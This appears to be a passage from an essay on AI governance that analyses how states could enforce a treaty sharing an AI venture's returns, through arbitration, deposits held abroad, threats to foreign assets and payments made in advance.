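A treaty could send disputes to arbitrators from neutral countries. This would help most against partial breaches, such as a special tax on foreign owners or a withheld dividend, where the host still wants to look law-abiding. Arbitration between states and investors is routine, and most countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards. But a host can plead national security, or it can refuse to pay, in which case the winner has to find property that a court will let it seize.

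Arbitration is slow. The Eurodif dispute lasted about twelve years. If AI computing capacity went on doubling every nine months, it would double sixteen times in that period, and the model in dispute would be worthless. The charter could name the arbitrators in advance and let them order payment within days, using money the host had already deposited in a third country.

On the earlier figures, a deposit of $200 billion would raise the value at which seizure becomes profitable from $2.1 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The deposit would protect the owners of a moderately successful venture but would give little protection if the venture became extremely valuable.

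Partners could also threaten property the host already has abroad, including the venture's data centres, which Bostrom mentions as a last resort. Such threats are credible, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but the freeze did not stop Russia's war. The host could bring its assets home before it broke the agreement, or seize its partners' investments in return. The risk of seizure would be a serious deterrent to the American allies, which have a great deal of money in the United States.

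A state that doubts all these protections can ask for more of its payment before the venture succeeds. If the mid-sized power thought the host had only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the offer of $13 billion would be worth $6.5 billion to it. A further $3.5 billion in cash on the day it closed its programme would bring the total to $10 billion and make up the shortfall. The host could not recover that cash by later refusing to honour the shares.
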